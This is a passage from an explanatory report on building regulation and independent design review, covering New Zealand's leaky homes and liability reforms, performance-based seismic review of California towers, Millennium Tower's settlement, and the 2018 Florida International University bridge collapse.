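The comparison understates the required gain, because Layton discounted the cost of the leaks but not the value of the building work. If that work was spread evenly over the period, discounting it in the same way reduces its value to about NZ$40 billion and nearly doubles the required gain, to about 3.5 percent. A gain of that size is still possible, but neither Layton nor Zuccollo and Hensen measured the gain, so the calculation shows only that the net cost is uncertain. It also has no bearing on whether the code caused the leaks, since a reform can cause serious damage and still be worth having. Layton says it would be wrong to conclude that the leaks did not matter.

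### "Not one leaky building complied"

Some practitioners defend the code more simply. The former architect in Building Today writes that no leaky building complied with it, and challenges anyone to find a face-sealed cladding in any New Zealand code before 2004. He sees the performance statements as the real code and thinks competent designers should have used their own knowledge to meet them.

Taken literally, this is almost certainly right. Clause E2 forbids walls that let in damaging water, so a wall that leaked and rotted did not comply. But a council had to judge the wall before anyone could see whether it leaked. A clause that identifies a bad wall only by its rot works like Hammurabi's law, which judged a builder by whether the house stood. It can help a court decide who was at fault, but it gives a reviewer very little basis for assessing a design.

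The official documents also contributed to the problem. One clause of the acceptable solution accepted proprietary seals and sealants for weatherproofing joints, and the industry widely treated this as an adequate minimum. Hunn and colleagues saw much damage clearly caused by relying on sealant. People could also disagree about whether a given wall complied. As late as 2008, John Gardiner, who later judged the safety net at Mangonui, had to settle a dispute between Auckland City Council and the owners of a house over the monolithic cladding on an extension (*Determination 2008/119*).

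### Who paid for the repairs

The 1991 Act left the protection of buyers mainly to the general law. New Zealand's courts confirmed in the Hamlin cases that owners could sue a council for careless checking, which they could not do in England. Liability was also "joint and several", so an owner could recover the whole loss from any one of the parties at fault. If a builder, a designer and a council were equally to blame for NZ$300,000 of damage, and the builder and designer no longer existed, the council would have to pay the full NZ$300,000 rather than its NZ$100,000 share. Because councils can raise money through local taxes, they were often the only party at fault still able to pay.

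In March 2010, the Court of Appeal confirmed that councils owed this duty to owners whether or not the owners lived in the building. The courts had not held the Building Industry Authority liable for defective work, but councils faced very large liabilities, so the central government created a repair scheme. It and a participating council each paid 25 percent of approved repair costs, and the owner gave up the right to sue either of them. Taxpayers with no connection to the houses paid part of the bill, and Layton warns that people who expect such rescues will take more risks.

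Owners whose houses failed slowly could be worse off, because the Act barred civil claims after 10 years. If a wall began to rot in its twelfth year, the owner had nobody to sue under the Act. The Building Industry Commission, which designed the reform, had recommended a public guarantee body to cover losses, similar to one that New Zealand had until 1987, but Parliament did not include it.

### More detailed rules after 2004

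Private certification collapsed before the law changed, because insurers stopped covering certifiers and the law at the time did not let them work uninsured. The Building Act 2004 kept the performance-based code but required every council that issues consents to be accredited, which includes an assessment of its technical competence, staff and procedures. Private firms could still apply if they had arrangements to protect consumers. Some years later, Layton found 69 accredited councils and no accredited private firms.

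The regulator also rewrote the acceptable solution for external moisture. When Hunn and colleagues asked for more prescriptive solutions, a revision was already under way that treated the wall as a system and specified stronger protection where the risk was higher. Builders now put face-sealed claddings over a cavity, so water that gets past the face can drain away. An inspector can check the cavity before the cladding covers it.

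New Zealand still has a performance-based code, but most people follow the published solutions. The former architect in Building Today complains that councils love this cookbook approach and that it discourages better design. Mumford also expects a more cautious system to slow innovation. Both drawbacks are real, but after 2004 a designer with a new kind of wall at least had a detailed solution to compare it with.

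The changes did not end the leaks. BRANZ (2020) reports that several recent studies found weathertightness problems in houses less than 10 years old. Its own research used a survey, focus groups and interviews, so it describes what people in the industry believe and does not measure how many houses leak. Participants mostly blamed the problems on the way the industry operates.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

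The current government has revived the complaint that building controls are slow and expensive. It has removed the need for a building consent for granny flats, made it easier to use building products certified overseas, and set targets for how quickly councils inspect. According to the New Zealand Government's *Speech* (2026), councils and other consent authorities carried out 97.8 percent of about 87,000 inspections within three working days in the June quarter of 2026.

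Shorter waits save builders money and do not necessarily make inspections worse. But the target measures only how soon an inspector arrives, and Hunn and colleagues had warned in 2002 that judging officials by speed encouraged the wrong behaviour. Overseas certification is similarly limited, because it can show that a panel is sound, but the leaks of the 1990s came mostly from the joints between products.

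Liability may change much more under the Building Amendment Bill, which would replace joint and several liability with proportionate liability, so that each party pays only its own share. In the earlier example, the council would pay NZ$100,000 and the owner would lose the other NZ$200,000 unless insurance or a warranty covered it. The bill passed its first reading on July 2, 2026, and *Building Amendment Bill* (2026), an article by the law firm Fee Langstone, still describes its provisions as proposals.

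To protect owners, the bill would require home warranties for most new homes and for major renovations costing NZ$100,000 or more, and would require designers to carry professional indemnity insurance. The New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026) explains that the bill would also let consent authorities combine their functions voluntarily. There were still 69 of these authorities, and a larger one could afford specialists that a small council cannot.

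A council that is liable only for its own share of a loss has less reason to refuse a sound but unfamiliar design, and less reason to examine a bad one closely. A warranty provider could take over some of that scrutiny, since it would pay for the failures, but only if it could judge the risk. In 2011, officials told ministers that private insurers had little interest in offering comprehensive cover for homes, partly because the cover had to last so long and partly because nobody had good information on how likely a house was to fail.

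## Tall buildings in California and the review of designs outside the code

Like New Zealand's councils, building officials in San Francisco and Los Angeles had to judge unfamiliar designs, but for far fewer buildings. The buildings were concrete towers designed to resist earthquakes in a way the prescriptive code did not allow. The officials had outside engineers examine each design, and over time the cities and the profession wrote down what a designer must show those engineers.

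### Why engineers wanted a single core

When an earthquake moves the ground under a tower sideways, the structure must transmit the forces that move the floors with it. In many concrete towers, most of these forces pass through a core, a box of thick walls around the lifts and stairs. Doorways divide the box into separate walls, and short, heavily reinforced coupling beams above the doorways tie the walls together. Designers intend these beams to crack and their steel to stretch in a severe earthquake, because this absorbs energy that would otherwise damage the walls.

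The American code limits the height of a building that relies on a core alone. *Seismic performance of reinforced concrete core wall buildings* (Tuna, Wallace and colleagues, 2012) gives the limit as 160 feet. The national loading standard, ASCE 7, raises it to 240 feet for buildings with a regular enough layout, so engineers usually speak of a 240-foot rule. Above that height, a concrete core needs a second system, normally a frame of rigidly joined beams and columns around the outside of the building. The frame must be able to resist at least a quarter of the earthquake force by itself. The code sets no height limit for this combination, called a dual system.

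The frame costs money and fills the outer walls with heavy beams and columns. According to ENR, leaving it out saved $5 to $7 per square foot, or $2.5 million to $3.5 million on a 500,000-square-foot tower. The best-known advocate of the change was Ron Klemencic, president of the Seattle firm Magnusson Klemencic Associates. He argued that the towers would also be better, because an engineer who cannot rely on the rule has to study how the building will behave. His firm designed such towers, so he stood to benefit from the change, but Hanson Tom, an engineer at San Francisco's Department of Building Inspection, partly agreed with him. Tom called the code a one-size-fits-all document geared to lower buildings.

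### The first approvals in San Francisco

Designers of core-only towers had to use the building code's clause on alternative materials and methods, but nobody had settled how to show that one earthquake-resisting system was equivalent to two.

Klemencic's firm waited at least twice as long as usual for the first approvals. ENR reported that one of its San Francisco designs took five years, on and off, and another took a year and a half, when a typical approval took about six months. A later ENR article gave about two years for the two Infinity towers, of 38 and 43 storeys, and one year for the 64-storey One Rincon Hill. The two articles may count from different starting points.

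For a time, San Francisco stopped reviewing performance-based high-rises. ENR reported that the moratorium ended when the Building Inspection Commission unanimously approved a guideline that let designers use analysis to justify a single system. The version now in the city's code is the San Francisco Department of Building Inspection's *Requirements and Guidelines for the Seismic Design of New Tall Buildings* (2008).

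A year's delay on a large tower can easily cost more than the frame. The developer of 301 Mission Street, a 58-storey block of flats later known as Millennium Tower, decided against the risk. The tower's structural engineer, Stephen DeSimone, told ENR that the client preferred to "manage a review process we had used before rather than face the unknown".

### From written criteria to acceptance limits

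Two guides now shape most of these designs. The Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center (PEER), at the University of California, Berkeley, issued its guide in 2010 and revised it in 2017. The Los Angeles Tall Buildings Structural Design Council, a group of engineers, has published its procedure since 2005. The Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety (LADBS) approved the council's 2017 edition for use, subject to prior approval of each project, in *Alternative Design Procedure for Seismic Analysis and Design of Tall Buildings*. The council has since issued a 2023 edition. *The 2015 Los Angeles Alternative Procedure for Seismic Analysis and Design* (Naeim, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) sets out the limits of the 2015 edition in detail.

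The engineer of record starts by writing the design criteria. In San Francisco, this document describes the structure, lists every exception to the prescriptive code, and states the methods of analysis and the limits the results must meet. The reviewers examine it and the director of the building department approves it. If the parties agree on the limits before the analysis, the designer can't easily relax them to suit a disappointing result.

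The criteria cover at least two levels of shaking. The milder one, the service-level earthquake, has an average return period of 43 years. If such earthquakes arrive at random, the chance of at least one during a given period is:

chance = 1 − e^(−years ÷ return period)

30 years: 1 − e^(−30 ÷ 43) ≈ 50 percent

The stronger level is the maximum considered earthquake. In PEER's case studies it had a return period of 2,475 years, or about a 2 percent chance of occurring in 50 years. The building should need only minor repairs after the weaker earthquake and should be very unlikely to collapse in the stronger one. As STRUCTURE magazine points out, engineers expect a building designed to the prescriptive code to meet such goals too, but nobody evaluates whether it does.

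A geotechnical engineer, who specialises in soil and rock, then helps choose ground motions for the site. These are mostly recordings from past earthquakes, adjusted in strength to match the local hazard. The San Francisco Department of Building Inspection requires at least seven pairs, each giving the movement in two horizontal directions. ASCE 7 has required at least eleven since its 2016 edition. Close to a fault, the ground can move in one long pulse, which pushes a tower that takes about five seconds to sway back and forth much further than rapid shaking of the same strength would. San Francisco therefore requires some of the records to contain such pulses where they apply.

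Next, the engineer runs every record through a three-dimensional computer model. The program recalculates the forces at each small step in time and changes the stiffness of the parts as they crack and yield. San Francisco requires laboratory tests or analysis to justify how the model represents each part that may yield. Some assumptions are still uncertain. The stiff basement floors restrain the core and change the forces in it, but nobody knows exactly how stiff they will be once they crack. Naeim and colleagues report that the council's solution is to run the analysis twice, once with a high estimate of that stiffness and once with a low one.

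The engineer compares the results, including storey drift, with the agreed limits. Storey drift is the distance one floor moves sideways relative to the floor below, divided by the storey's height. At 3 percent drift on a 10-foot storey, the upper floor moves 3.6 inches relative to the lower one. The limits differ for ductile parts, which can stretch or bend a long way before they fail, and brittle parts, which fail suddenly.

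| | Service-level earthquake | Maximum considered earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Minor repairs, normal use | Low probability of collapse |
| Storey drift | 0.5 percent | 3 percent, averaged over the records |
| Ductile parts | Demand up to 1.5 times capacity | Movement within the range that tests or analysis support |
| Critical brittle parts | Demand up to 0.7 times capacity | Capacity at least 1.5 times the average demand |

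The drift limit for the stronger earthquake comes from San Francisco, and the limits on demand come from the Los Angeles procedure for ordinary buildings. If the average shear force at the bottom of a core wall is 6,000 kips over all the records, the Los Angeles rule requires a capacity of at least 9,000 kips, because shear can break a wall suddenly. San Francisco typically uses the average plus one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results are spread. With a standard deviation of 1,200 kips, its figure would be 7,200 kips, which shows that competent engineers can set quite different margins for the same wall.

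The guidelines also differ in how much of the prescriptive code they keep. San Francisco still requires a code-level analysis, which sets a minimum strength and stiffness, but PEER's guide dropped that requirement. Ronald Hamburger, who chaired the group that wrote the guide, told ENR that earlier designers had applied the code with a few exceptions and then used a performance analysis to justify the exceptions. Keeping the code check protects against a bad model, since the building must have a certain strength whatever the model predicts, but it also keeps limits that may have little to do with how a tower behaves. The council's 2023 edition includes a paper, described in GeoEngineers' *White Paper Aims to Streamline Seismic Design Process for Tall Buildings*, that offers a way to tell when the code-level earthquake governs the design, so that engineers can skip the separate service-level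 analysis.

### The target chance of collapse

For an ordinary building, the national standard's target is at most a 10 percent chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake. A tower's engineer normally shows that a model of the building meets the limits on drift and force, without calculating the chance of collapse. Everyone involved accepts this as sufficient evidence that collapse is unlikely.

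The number of runs is too small to measure the chance directly. If the true chance were 20 percent, twice the target, and each record were an independent trial of a perfect model, the chance of seeing no collapse would be:

seven records: 0.8⁷ ≈ 21 percent

eleven records: 0.8¹¹ ≈ 9 percent

An unacceptable design could therefore pass seven runs about one time in five. The limits guard against this because they are set well short of collapse, so a weak design should usually exceed one of them first. How much protection they give depends on how well the model represents the building. San Francisco's bulletin quotes a warning by the Structural Engineers Association of Northern California that engineers' "ability to accurately predict the earthquake performance of a specific building is limited".

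At the end of a San Francisco review, the structural reviewer must state in writing that the design is equivalent in strength, durability and seismic resistance to one that follows the prescriptive rules. But FEMA's *Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High Seismic Regions* notes recent studies in which some kinds of code-conforming structure had a predicted chance of collapse above the 10 percent target. A tower equivalent to such a structure would miss the target too, so engineers have a reason to judge towers against explicit goals rather than against the code.

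Some engineers thought towers should meet stricter goals than ordinary buildings because they hold so many people. Jack Moehle, the Berkeley professor who started PEER's guide, told ENR that his group could find no justification for requiring this in general, apart from concerns about cladding and permanent lean, which the guide covers. San Francisco's *Tall Buildings Safety Strategy* (2019) later moved toward stricter goals. It recommended standards based on recovery, so that designers would consider how soon people could use a building again as well as whether it would stay standing.

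### How Los Angeles chooses and controls reviewers

A plan checker cannot judge a performance-based design in a few days. Moehle writes that such a design requires, among other things, peer review by independent experts, partly to reassure the building official. Los Angeles requires a review panel for every performance-based structure and for some other complex ones, and LADBS's *Structural / Seismic Peer Review Protocol* (2020) sets out the process.

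The panel has a structural engineer and a geotechnical engineer, both licensed in California and experienced with similar buildings. The city adds a university professor with research and testing experience if the building has more than 40 storeys, an unusual structural system or unconventional materials. This is sensible because, when no practising engineer has designed anything similar, someone who has tested similar parts to failure in a laboratory may be the best judge available.

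The designers first send the city a description of the structure and the method of analysis. The city then recommends reviewers from a roster it has approved, and the project team chooses among them. The owner pays for the review on top of the normal permit fees, but the contract must state that the reviewers work on behalf of the city.

Both sides must declare in writing that they have no conflict of interest. The protocol rules out a reviewer who:

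- has been in litigation with or against a member of the project team
- bid for the project and lost
- currently works for the project team
- is currently working on another project with any of its members

Apart from those on lawsuits and lost bids, these rules cover only current ties. Few engineers have the experience to review a core-only tower, and they tend to know each other. An engineer who reviews a rival's tower this year may need that rival's approval next year, which could make the reviewer too lenient. The rules don't address this, but barring everyone with past connections would leave the city with reviewers who know less about towers.

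All communication between the designers and the panel, including phone calls, goes through city staff. The parties log every reviewer comment and every written answer by the engineer of record, so others can read the exchange later, which nobody could do for the connection at the Hyatt Regency.

The panel signs off in three letters. In the first it accepts the design criteria, in the second the ground motions, and in the third the finished design, which must meet the accepted criteria and ground motions. A developer can ask for earlier approval to begin excavation and foundations, or the structure up to street level. This saves months, but the panel may then find a problem in the tower after the contractor has poured the concrete beneath it.

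San Francisco used to have the developer contract with the reviewers, although they answered to the director of the building department. Under the San Francisco Department of Building Inspection's *Guidelines and Procedures for Structural, Geotechnical, and Seismic Hazard Engineering Design Review* (2018), the director alone selects the reviewers, and the city signs their contracts and pays them. This protects the reviewers' independence more than any other arrangement described here. In Miami, by contrast, the designer of a bridge that collapsed in 2018 hired the reviewer. San Francisco's arrangement also costs the city more to administer. The San Francisco Department of Building Inspection (2022) asked to raise the limit on its contracts for outside reviewers from $2 million to $9.5 million over nine years.

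San Francisco's independent reviewers typically only spot-check the calculations and drawings, and do limited analyses of their own where appropriate. If they and the designer cannot agree, they report this to the director, who decides. Reviewers in both cities give a professional opinion. Under San Francisco's rules, the engineer of record remains solely responsible for the design.

### Towers designed both ways

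PEER tested its guide by having experienced firms design the same towers both to the code and to performance goals. These studies come closer than most to the systematic comparison that Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead looked for in 2002 and did not find. Tuna and colleagues report on two of the towers, both 42 storeys tall and in downtown Los Angeles, one with a core only and the other with a dual system. The code-based version of the core-only tower followed every rule except the height limit.

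The researchers ran computer models of each design through 15 pairs of ground motions at each of five levels of shaking, from a 25-year to a 4,975-year earthquake. They estimated the damage and the cost of repairs, and a professional estimator priced the construction.

| | Construction cost per square foot | Median repair cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core only, by code except for height | $326 | $326,000 |
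| Core only, by PEER's guide | $332 | $282,000 |
| Dual system, by code | $348 | $323,000 |
| Dual system, by PEER's guide | $411 | $269,000 |

Designing to PEER's guide raised the cost of the core-only tower by about 2 percent and cut its expected repairs by about 13 percent. For the dual system, it raised the cost by 18 percent and cut expected repairs by 17 percent. The performance-based designs had thicker, stronger core walls and weaker coupling beams, so in severe shaking the beams bent much further and the walls were damaged less.

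The prescriptive code, however, did not allow the first core-only design at that height, so a developer's practical choice was between a dual system designed by code and a single core designed by performance. On these figures, the single core was $16 per square foot cheaper to build and needed about 13 percent less repair. This supports Klemencic's claim about cost, and the saving is larger than the $5 to $7 that ENR reported, though the estimates come from different years and buildings.

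In the most extreme shaking, the second system reduced storey drift from about 4 percent in the core-only tower to 2.5 percent in the tower with a frame. A reader who cares mainly about very rare earthquakes could reasonably prefer the frame despite its cost.

Tuna and colleagues compared computer models with each other, using much the same kind of analysis that engineers had used to design the towers. The comparison would not reveal any error that such models share. The researchers also assumed rigid foundations, so the study does not show what happens when the ground gives way.

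Strong shaking would provide a better test. Surviving weak earthquakes proves little about how a tower would perform in a strong one, just as the deck at Champlain Towers South stood for forty years before it collapsed. In Los Angeles, LADBS's *Structural Monitoring Equipment in Buildings Designed with Nonlinear Response History Procedure* (2023) requires instruments in new buildings designed with this kind of simulation, so engineers can compare the recorded movements with the predicted ones. San Francisco Planning (2019) cites a federal estimate of a 72 percent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more before 2043, though even that earthquake might not shake any one tower as hard as its designers assumed.

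### Millennium Tower

These arguments about cores did not apply to Millennium Tower, because its engineers gave it a dual system and followed the 1997 Uniform Building Code. Hamburger, in *Stabilizing San Francisco's Leaning Tower*, describes its foundation, a 10-foot-thick concrete slab on about 940 piles, as conventional for the city's high-rises. The piles ended in dense sand between 50 and 85 feet below street level. Clay and other sediment lay under the sand, and bedrock was more than 150 feet further down.

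The geotechnical report predicted 4 to 6 inches of settlement over the life of the project. By 2009, as construction neared completion, the tower had sunk 10 inches. Settlement reached nearly 14 inches by 2014 and more than 16 by 2015. ENR's *Foundation Fix to Start Next Month on San Francisco's Troubled Millennium Tower* gives a figure of 17.3 inches. The slab also sank unevenly, so the tower leaned. Press reports of the time often gave the tilt as 2 inches, which was the tilt at the base. Hamburger gives a tilt at the roof of about 14 inches by 2014.

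Hamburger's account should be read with some care, because the developer's lawyers first hired his firm to find out whether the settlement had made the tower unsafe, and the firm later designed the repair. The firm found that the settlement had not appreciably weakened the structure. City inspectors also judged the building safe to live in, and the owners' loss was mainly in the value of their homes.

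### The dispute over the neighbours

Wet clay settles slowly because water has to leave it before its particles can move closer together. The particles carry only part of the weight above them, and the water carries the rest:

load on the particles = total load − water pressure

A builder can therefore compress the clay by adding weight on top or by pumping out groundwater, and both happened at 301 Mission Street. The tower pressed on the ground with about 11,000 pounds per square foot. Contractors also pumped out groundwater for the tower's project, which included a five-storey underground garage, and for developments next door. Lowering the groundwater by 10 feet, for example, would add about 620 pounds per square foot to the load on the clay particles. The tower's load is much larger, but it spreads out and weakens with depth, while pumping can affect the whole thickness of the clay.

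The tower's owner blamed the Transbay Transit Center, a large station under construction on the neighbouring site, according to Architectural Record's *San Francisco's Sinking Millennium Tower Riles Residents* (2016). Transit officials replied that the tower was sinking because its piles did not reach bedrock. The timing partly supports the officials, because the tower had already settled 10 inches by 2009, before the main excavation for the station. The forecast was therefore badly wrong even without the station's effects, though the later pumping may still have added to the settlement. Hamburger attributes the settlement to both the tower's weight and the long-term lowering of groundwater for the tower and its neighbours.

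The parties settled their lawsuits. A spokeswoman for the transit authority told the San Francisco Chronicle that the agreement did not determine who had caused the movement (*Fix seeks to right leaning building*, 2020).

### What the reviewers had not reviewed

The developer paid for the tower's peer review, and Moehle was one of the two reviewers. In testimony reported by Construction Dive, he said he had reviewed the structure and the concrete slab beneath it, but nothing lower. He had found that the foundation complied with the code, but was not qualified to say whether it would work in a larger context. Nobody had hired a geotechnical engineer to review the soil report.

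The second reviewer, Hardip Pannu, testified that he had repeatedly stressed in letters that his analysis left out the Transbay project, because he "had no idea" how it might affect the tower. NBC Bay Area found minutes of a February 2006 meeting at which Hanson Tom, the city engineer who later worked on the rules for core-only towers, said that considering the project was "not the responsibility" of the reviewers. One of Tom's colleagues had raised the issue at that meeting. The city therefore knew about the issue but had decided that it lay outside the review, and nobody else examined it.

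Both reviewers seem to have been open about the limits of their work. But a project with two expert reviewers looks thoroughly reviewed, so an official or a buyer had little reason to ask which parts they had left out. The three stamps on the Hyatt Regency's shop drawings had similarly made those drawings look more thoroughly checked than they were.

Millennium Tower's developer would probably not have gotten a better review by choosing a performance-based design. The extra analysis for a core-only tower deals with earthquakes, but Millennium Tower sank under its own weight. Los Angeles's current protocol puts a geotechnical engineer on the panel, but it confines the review to seismic performance and does not list long-term settlement among its subjects. PEER's *Guidelines for Performance-Based Seismic Design of Tall Buildings* (2017) come closer to covering settlement, because they call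 for reviewers who understand foundations and the soil that supports them.

The tower also shows that the design of a conventional building can depend heavily on prediction. The prescriptive code specified what kind of frame the tower needed, and a plan checker could confirm that it had one. But engineers had to predict how far a deep layer of clay would settle at this site under this building's weight, and no rule could replace that prediction. It needed independent examination as much as any earthquake simulation did.

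### The geotechnical review rule and the repair

San Francisco changed its rules after the settlement became public. ENR's *San Francisco Issues Rules for High-Rise Foundations* reported that interim guidelines added one or two geotechnical reviewers to the panel for every new building of 240 feet or more, whether or not it followed the prescriptive code. The city made the rule permanent in its 2018 bulletin. On the softest soils and where the ground may liquefy in an earthquake, the panel needs two geotechnical reviewers, or one if the piles reach bedrock.

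Among other subjects, these reviewers may cover predicted settlement, the effects of construction, and long-term interaction with neighbouring foundations, all of which went unreviewed at 301 Mission Street. The city may also require a geotechnical review of a lower building on compressible clay, or of a project that lowers groundwater by more than 10 feet next to a major structure. Reviewing projects that lower groundwater helps protect existing towers from new projects nearby, which a review of the tower alone could not do.

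The repair of Millennium Tower went through the new process. Hamburger's firm proposed drilling 52 piles to bedrock along the north and west sides and using jacks to move about a fifth of the building's weight onto them. The homeowners' consultant had wanted several hundred piles under the whole slab, but the parties could not agree to pay for that. The city appointed two structural and two geotechnical engineers, who met the designers eleven times and kept a log of their comments.

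The Engineering Design Review Team (2019) told the city in a letter that it saw no reason to withhold the permit. The site and the strength of the old slab, rather than a performance target for the tower, had mostly determined the number and size of the piles. The reviewers therefore checked mainly that the work would not make the building less compliant with the earthquake rules or create irregularities. Because so much about the clay was uncertain, they recommended that engineers monitor the tower for ten years after construction and that the reviewers stay involved throughout.

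The contractors eventually installed 18 piles instead of 52. The Real Deal's *Leaning Millennium Tower of SF completes $100M engineering fix* (June 2023) reported that the tower stood one inch straighter and that Hamburger said the upgrade had succeeded. *Closure to "Foundation Settlement and Tilt of Millennium Tower in San Francisco"* (Stewart, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) cites an NBC Bay Area report from later in 2023, whose headline stated that the tower was tilting further west than ever after an early recovery. Hamburger had expected the new piles to lose some load as the old ones rebounded, and had designed the jacks so that engineers could adjust them later.

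## The Florida International University bridge, Miami, 2018

Florida's bridge rules, like San Francisco's rules for tall buildings, required independent peer review of unusual designs. This requirement covered the footbridge that Florida International University was building over SW 8th Street, an eight-lane road, and an outside firm certified the design. On March 15, 2018, at about 1:46 p.m., the unfinished bridge's 174-foot main span fell onto cars waiting at a red light. One construction worker and five people in the cars died, and ten others were injured.

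The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency responsible for investigating major transport accidents, studied the collapse for 19 months. Its report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), gives the probable cause as the designer's errors in calculating the strength of one connection and the load on it. The report lists the inadequate peer review among the contributing causes.

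The university owned the project and hired a contractor, MCM, to design and build the bridge. MCM hired FIGG Bridge Engineers to design it, and FIGG hired Louis Berger to peer-review the design. The university also hired Bolton, Perez and Associates to inspect the construction. Because the project used federal money, the Florida Department of Transportation supervised it, but left daily management to the university, which had no licensed engineers on staff.

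### One truss and no second path

A truss is a frame of straight members joined in triangles. Most truss bridges have two trusses, one along each side. Most are also made of steel, because some truss members are usually in tension and concrete is only about a tenth as strong in tension as in compression. The university's bridge had one concrete truss, running down the middle of the walkway. The deck formed the bottom of the truss and a concrete canopy 15 feet above it formed the top, with a single row of diagonal and vertical members between them. The NTSB found no other bridge of this design.

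The university's design criteria asked for a distinctive landmark, and FIGG made the bridge look cable-stayed, as if its deck hung from cables fanning out from a tall mast. Ten steel pipes were to run from a 109-foot mast down to the canopy. They would have reduced the vibration from people walking but would not have held the bridge up. FIGG lined up each diagonal with a pipe, so the diagonals all had different lengths and angles. The contractor had not yet built the mast or installed the pipes when the span fell.

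If a member fails in a bridge with two trusses, the other truss may carry enough of the load to keep the bridge standing. Engineers call this redundancy. The applicable bridge code, published by the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), recommends multiple load paths unless there are compelling reasons against them, and raises the design load by at least 5 percent for members without a backup. FIGG classified its bridge as redundant and left out the increase.

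After the collapse, FIGG maintained that the bridge was redundant because it had many steel tendons in the deck and rods in the diagonals. The NTSB accepted that these gave individual parts some internal backup, but said the whole bridge would still fall if one member failed. Designing for 5 percent more load would not have saved the span. Classifying the bridge as redundant mattered more once cracks appeared, because a designer who believed other members could carry the load had less reason to be alarmed.

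### The connection that failed

The collapse began at the north end, where two members met the deck. Member 11 was a diagonal that came down at about 32 degrees, so it pushed down on the deck and also northward, toward the end of the bridge. Member 12 was a vertical post just north of it. The contractor cast the members on top of the deck after the deck had hardened, so the northward force had to cross a cold joint, the surface where new concrete meets old.

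Steel bars crossing this joint and friction between the two surfaces resisted sliding. The friction depended on the clamping force, which is the force pressing the surfaces together. With the values FIGG chose for friction and for the bond between the surfaces, the code's formula becomes:

capacity = 0.9 × (area of steel × strength of steel + clamping force)

FIGG calculated a demand of less than 1,000 kips at this connection. After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each modelled the span with different software and got between 1,806 and 1,846 kips. FIGG's own model of the finished bridge had given a closer figure, about 2,000 kips, but FIGG used the lower figure from other models. The NTSB could not determine why.

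FIGG also overestimated the joint's capacity, by about 20 percent according to the federal check. As part of the safety margin, the code multiplied the bridge's weight by 1.25, but part of that weight strengthened the joint by pressing its surfaces together. FIGG multiplied this helpful force by 1.25 too, and added the weight of pedestrians, who would not always be there. Under the code, only permanent clamping forces count. The code does not explicitly require a reduced weight in this calculation, although the federal engineers strongly recommend one.

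These errors left the joint with far too little steel. FIGG provided eight bars with a total area of 4.8 square inches, and the NTSB estimates that the joint needed about 13 square inches more. The code allowed a steel strength of 60 kips per square inch, so the missing steel would have added:

0.9 × 13 × 60 ≈ 700 kips

Subtracting this from a demand of about 1,830 kips suggests that the joint's capacity was roughly 1,100 kips and its demand-to-capacity ratio was about 1.6. This calculation is rough, since the NTSB gives the 13 square inches to show the scale of the error.

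Four vertical pipe sleeves and a drain pipe passed through the connection and weakened it further by leaving hollows in the concrete. FIGG had also placed two of the eight bars where the first crack could pass above them, so they did nothing to hold the crack closed.

The condition of the joint's surface may be an alternative explanation. FIGG's calculations assumed that the contractor would roughen the hardened deck to a depth of a quarter inch before casting the members. FIGG's drawings specified this for some joints but not for this one, and the contractor did not roughen it. The NTSB concluded that even a roughened joint would have been too weak for its design load and "could have failed". This wording leaves open whether a roughened joint would have survived that afternoon, when the bridge carried little more than its own weight.

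The Federal Highway Administration was an interested party, since it administered the grant and helped review the plans. But its four models gave closely matching results, and FIGG's own model of the finished bridge gave an even higher demand.

### How FIGG hired its reviewer

Florida placed the bridge in "category 2", partly because its design concepts and construction techniques had been used in the state for less than five years. For such bridges, the state's manual required an independent peer reviewer to verify the design separately, with different software, rather than only check the designer's calculations.

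FIGG and MCM had proposed that another FIGG office do the review. On June 30, 2016, state officials told FIGG that it needed an outside firm, whose fee FIGG had not included in its price. Louis Berger bid $110,000, and two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. On August 10, Louis Berger told FIGG that its bid was for a very thorough review and that a lower fee might mean less effort, but it asked for a chance to make a final offer. The next day, FIGG and Louis Berger agreed on $61,000 for the same work, just below the lowest rival bid. Louis Berger also cut its schedule from ten weeks to seven to meet FIGG's requirements.

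ENR describes this as FIGG cutting the reviewer's fee. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that Louis Berger had lowered its bid to get the business. Both can be true. MCM later agreed to cover the cost, but FIGG chose the reviewer, negotiated the price and deadline, and held the contract. A designer in that position has a commercial reason to prefer a quick, inexpensive review, even if it wants its errors found. In Los Angeles, by contrast, the city recommends the reviewers for a tower, and they must work on the city's behalf.

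Louis Berger was also not qualified for the job under Florida's rules. The state required a firm working on complex concrete bridges to employ at least three licensed engineers, each with five years of experience designing them. Louis Berger applied for this qualification in 2013, but the state turned it down because the engineers' résumés did not show the required experience. A data-processing error then put the firm on the state website's list of qualified firms. When FIGG asked in July 2016, Louis Berger said it was qualified and referred to the website.

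Any of the three parties could have caught this. Louis Berger had received the state's refusal. FIGG could have asked to see the letter that the state sends to every firm it approves. The state had the correct information in its records but did not check them when Louis Berger's certificates arrived.

### What the reviewer left out

Louis Berger built a computer model of the finished bridge and calculated the forces in its members. The firm did not check the connections between the members and the deck or canopy, or analyse the stages of construction, when the main span had to stand by itself. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the connections, but that FIGG had not agreed to the budget and time for it. The NTSB found no evidence that the two firms had reduced the scope of work in their contract.

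Leaving the connections out of the review probably mattered more than leaving out the construction stages. FIGG's model of the finished bridge showed a very high demand at the north end, so if Louis Berger's model gave a similar force in member 11, the reviewer already had most of what was needed to check the connection there. The reviewer still had to calculate the horizontal part of that force and put the steel and the clamping force into the code's formula.

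Louis Berger nevertheless certified in February 2017 that the plans for the deck, truss and canopy complied with state and federal requirements. The certificate did not mention that the connections were unchecked. Millennium Tower's reviewers, by comparison, had recorded at least some of what they did not review. The state's manual made it easier to skip the connections, because it called for a comprehensive review but did not specifically list them. The NTSB thinks the collapse might not have happened if the manual had required a qualified reviewer to check them.

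The state could have noticed earlier that a step was missing. Its manual required the reviewer to submit comments and a first certificate when the plans were 90 percent complete, but officials agreed to accept those plans for the main structure without any review documents. They later said the final certificate covered the same work.

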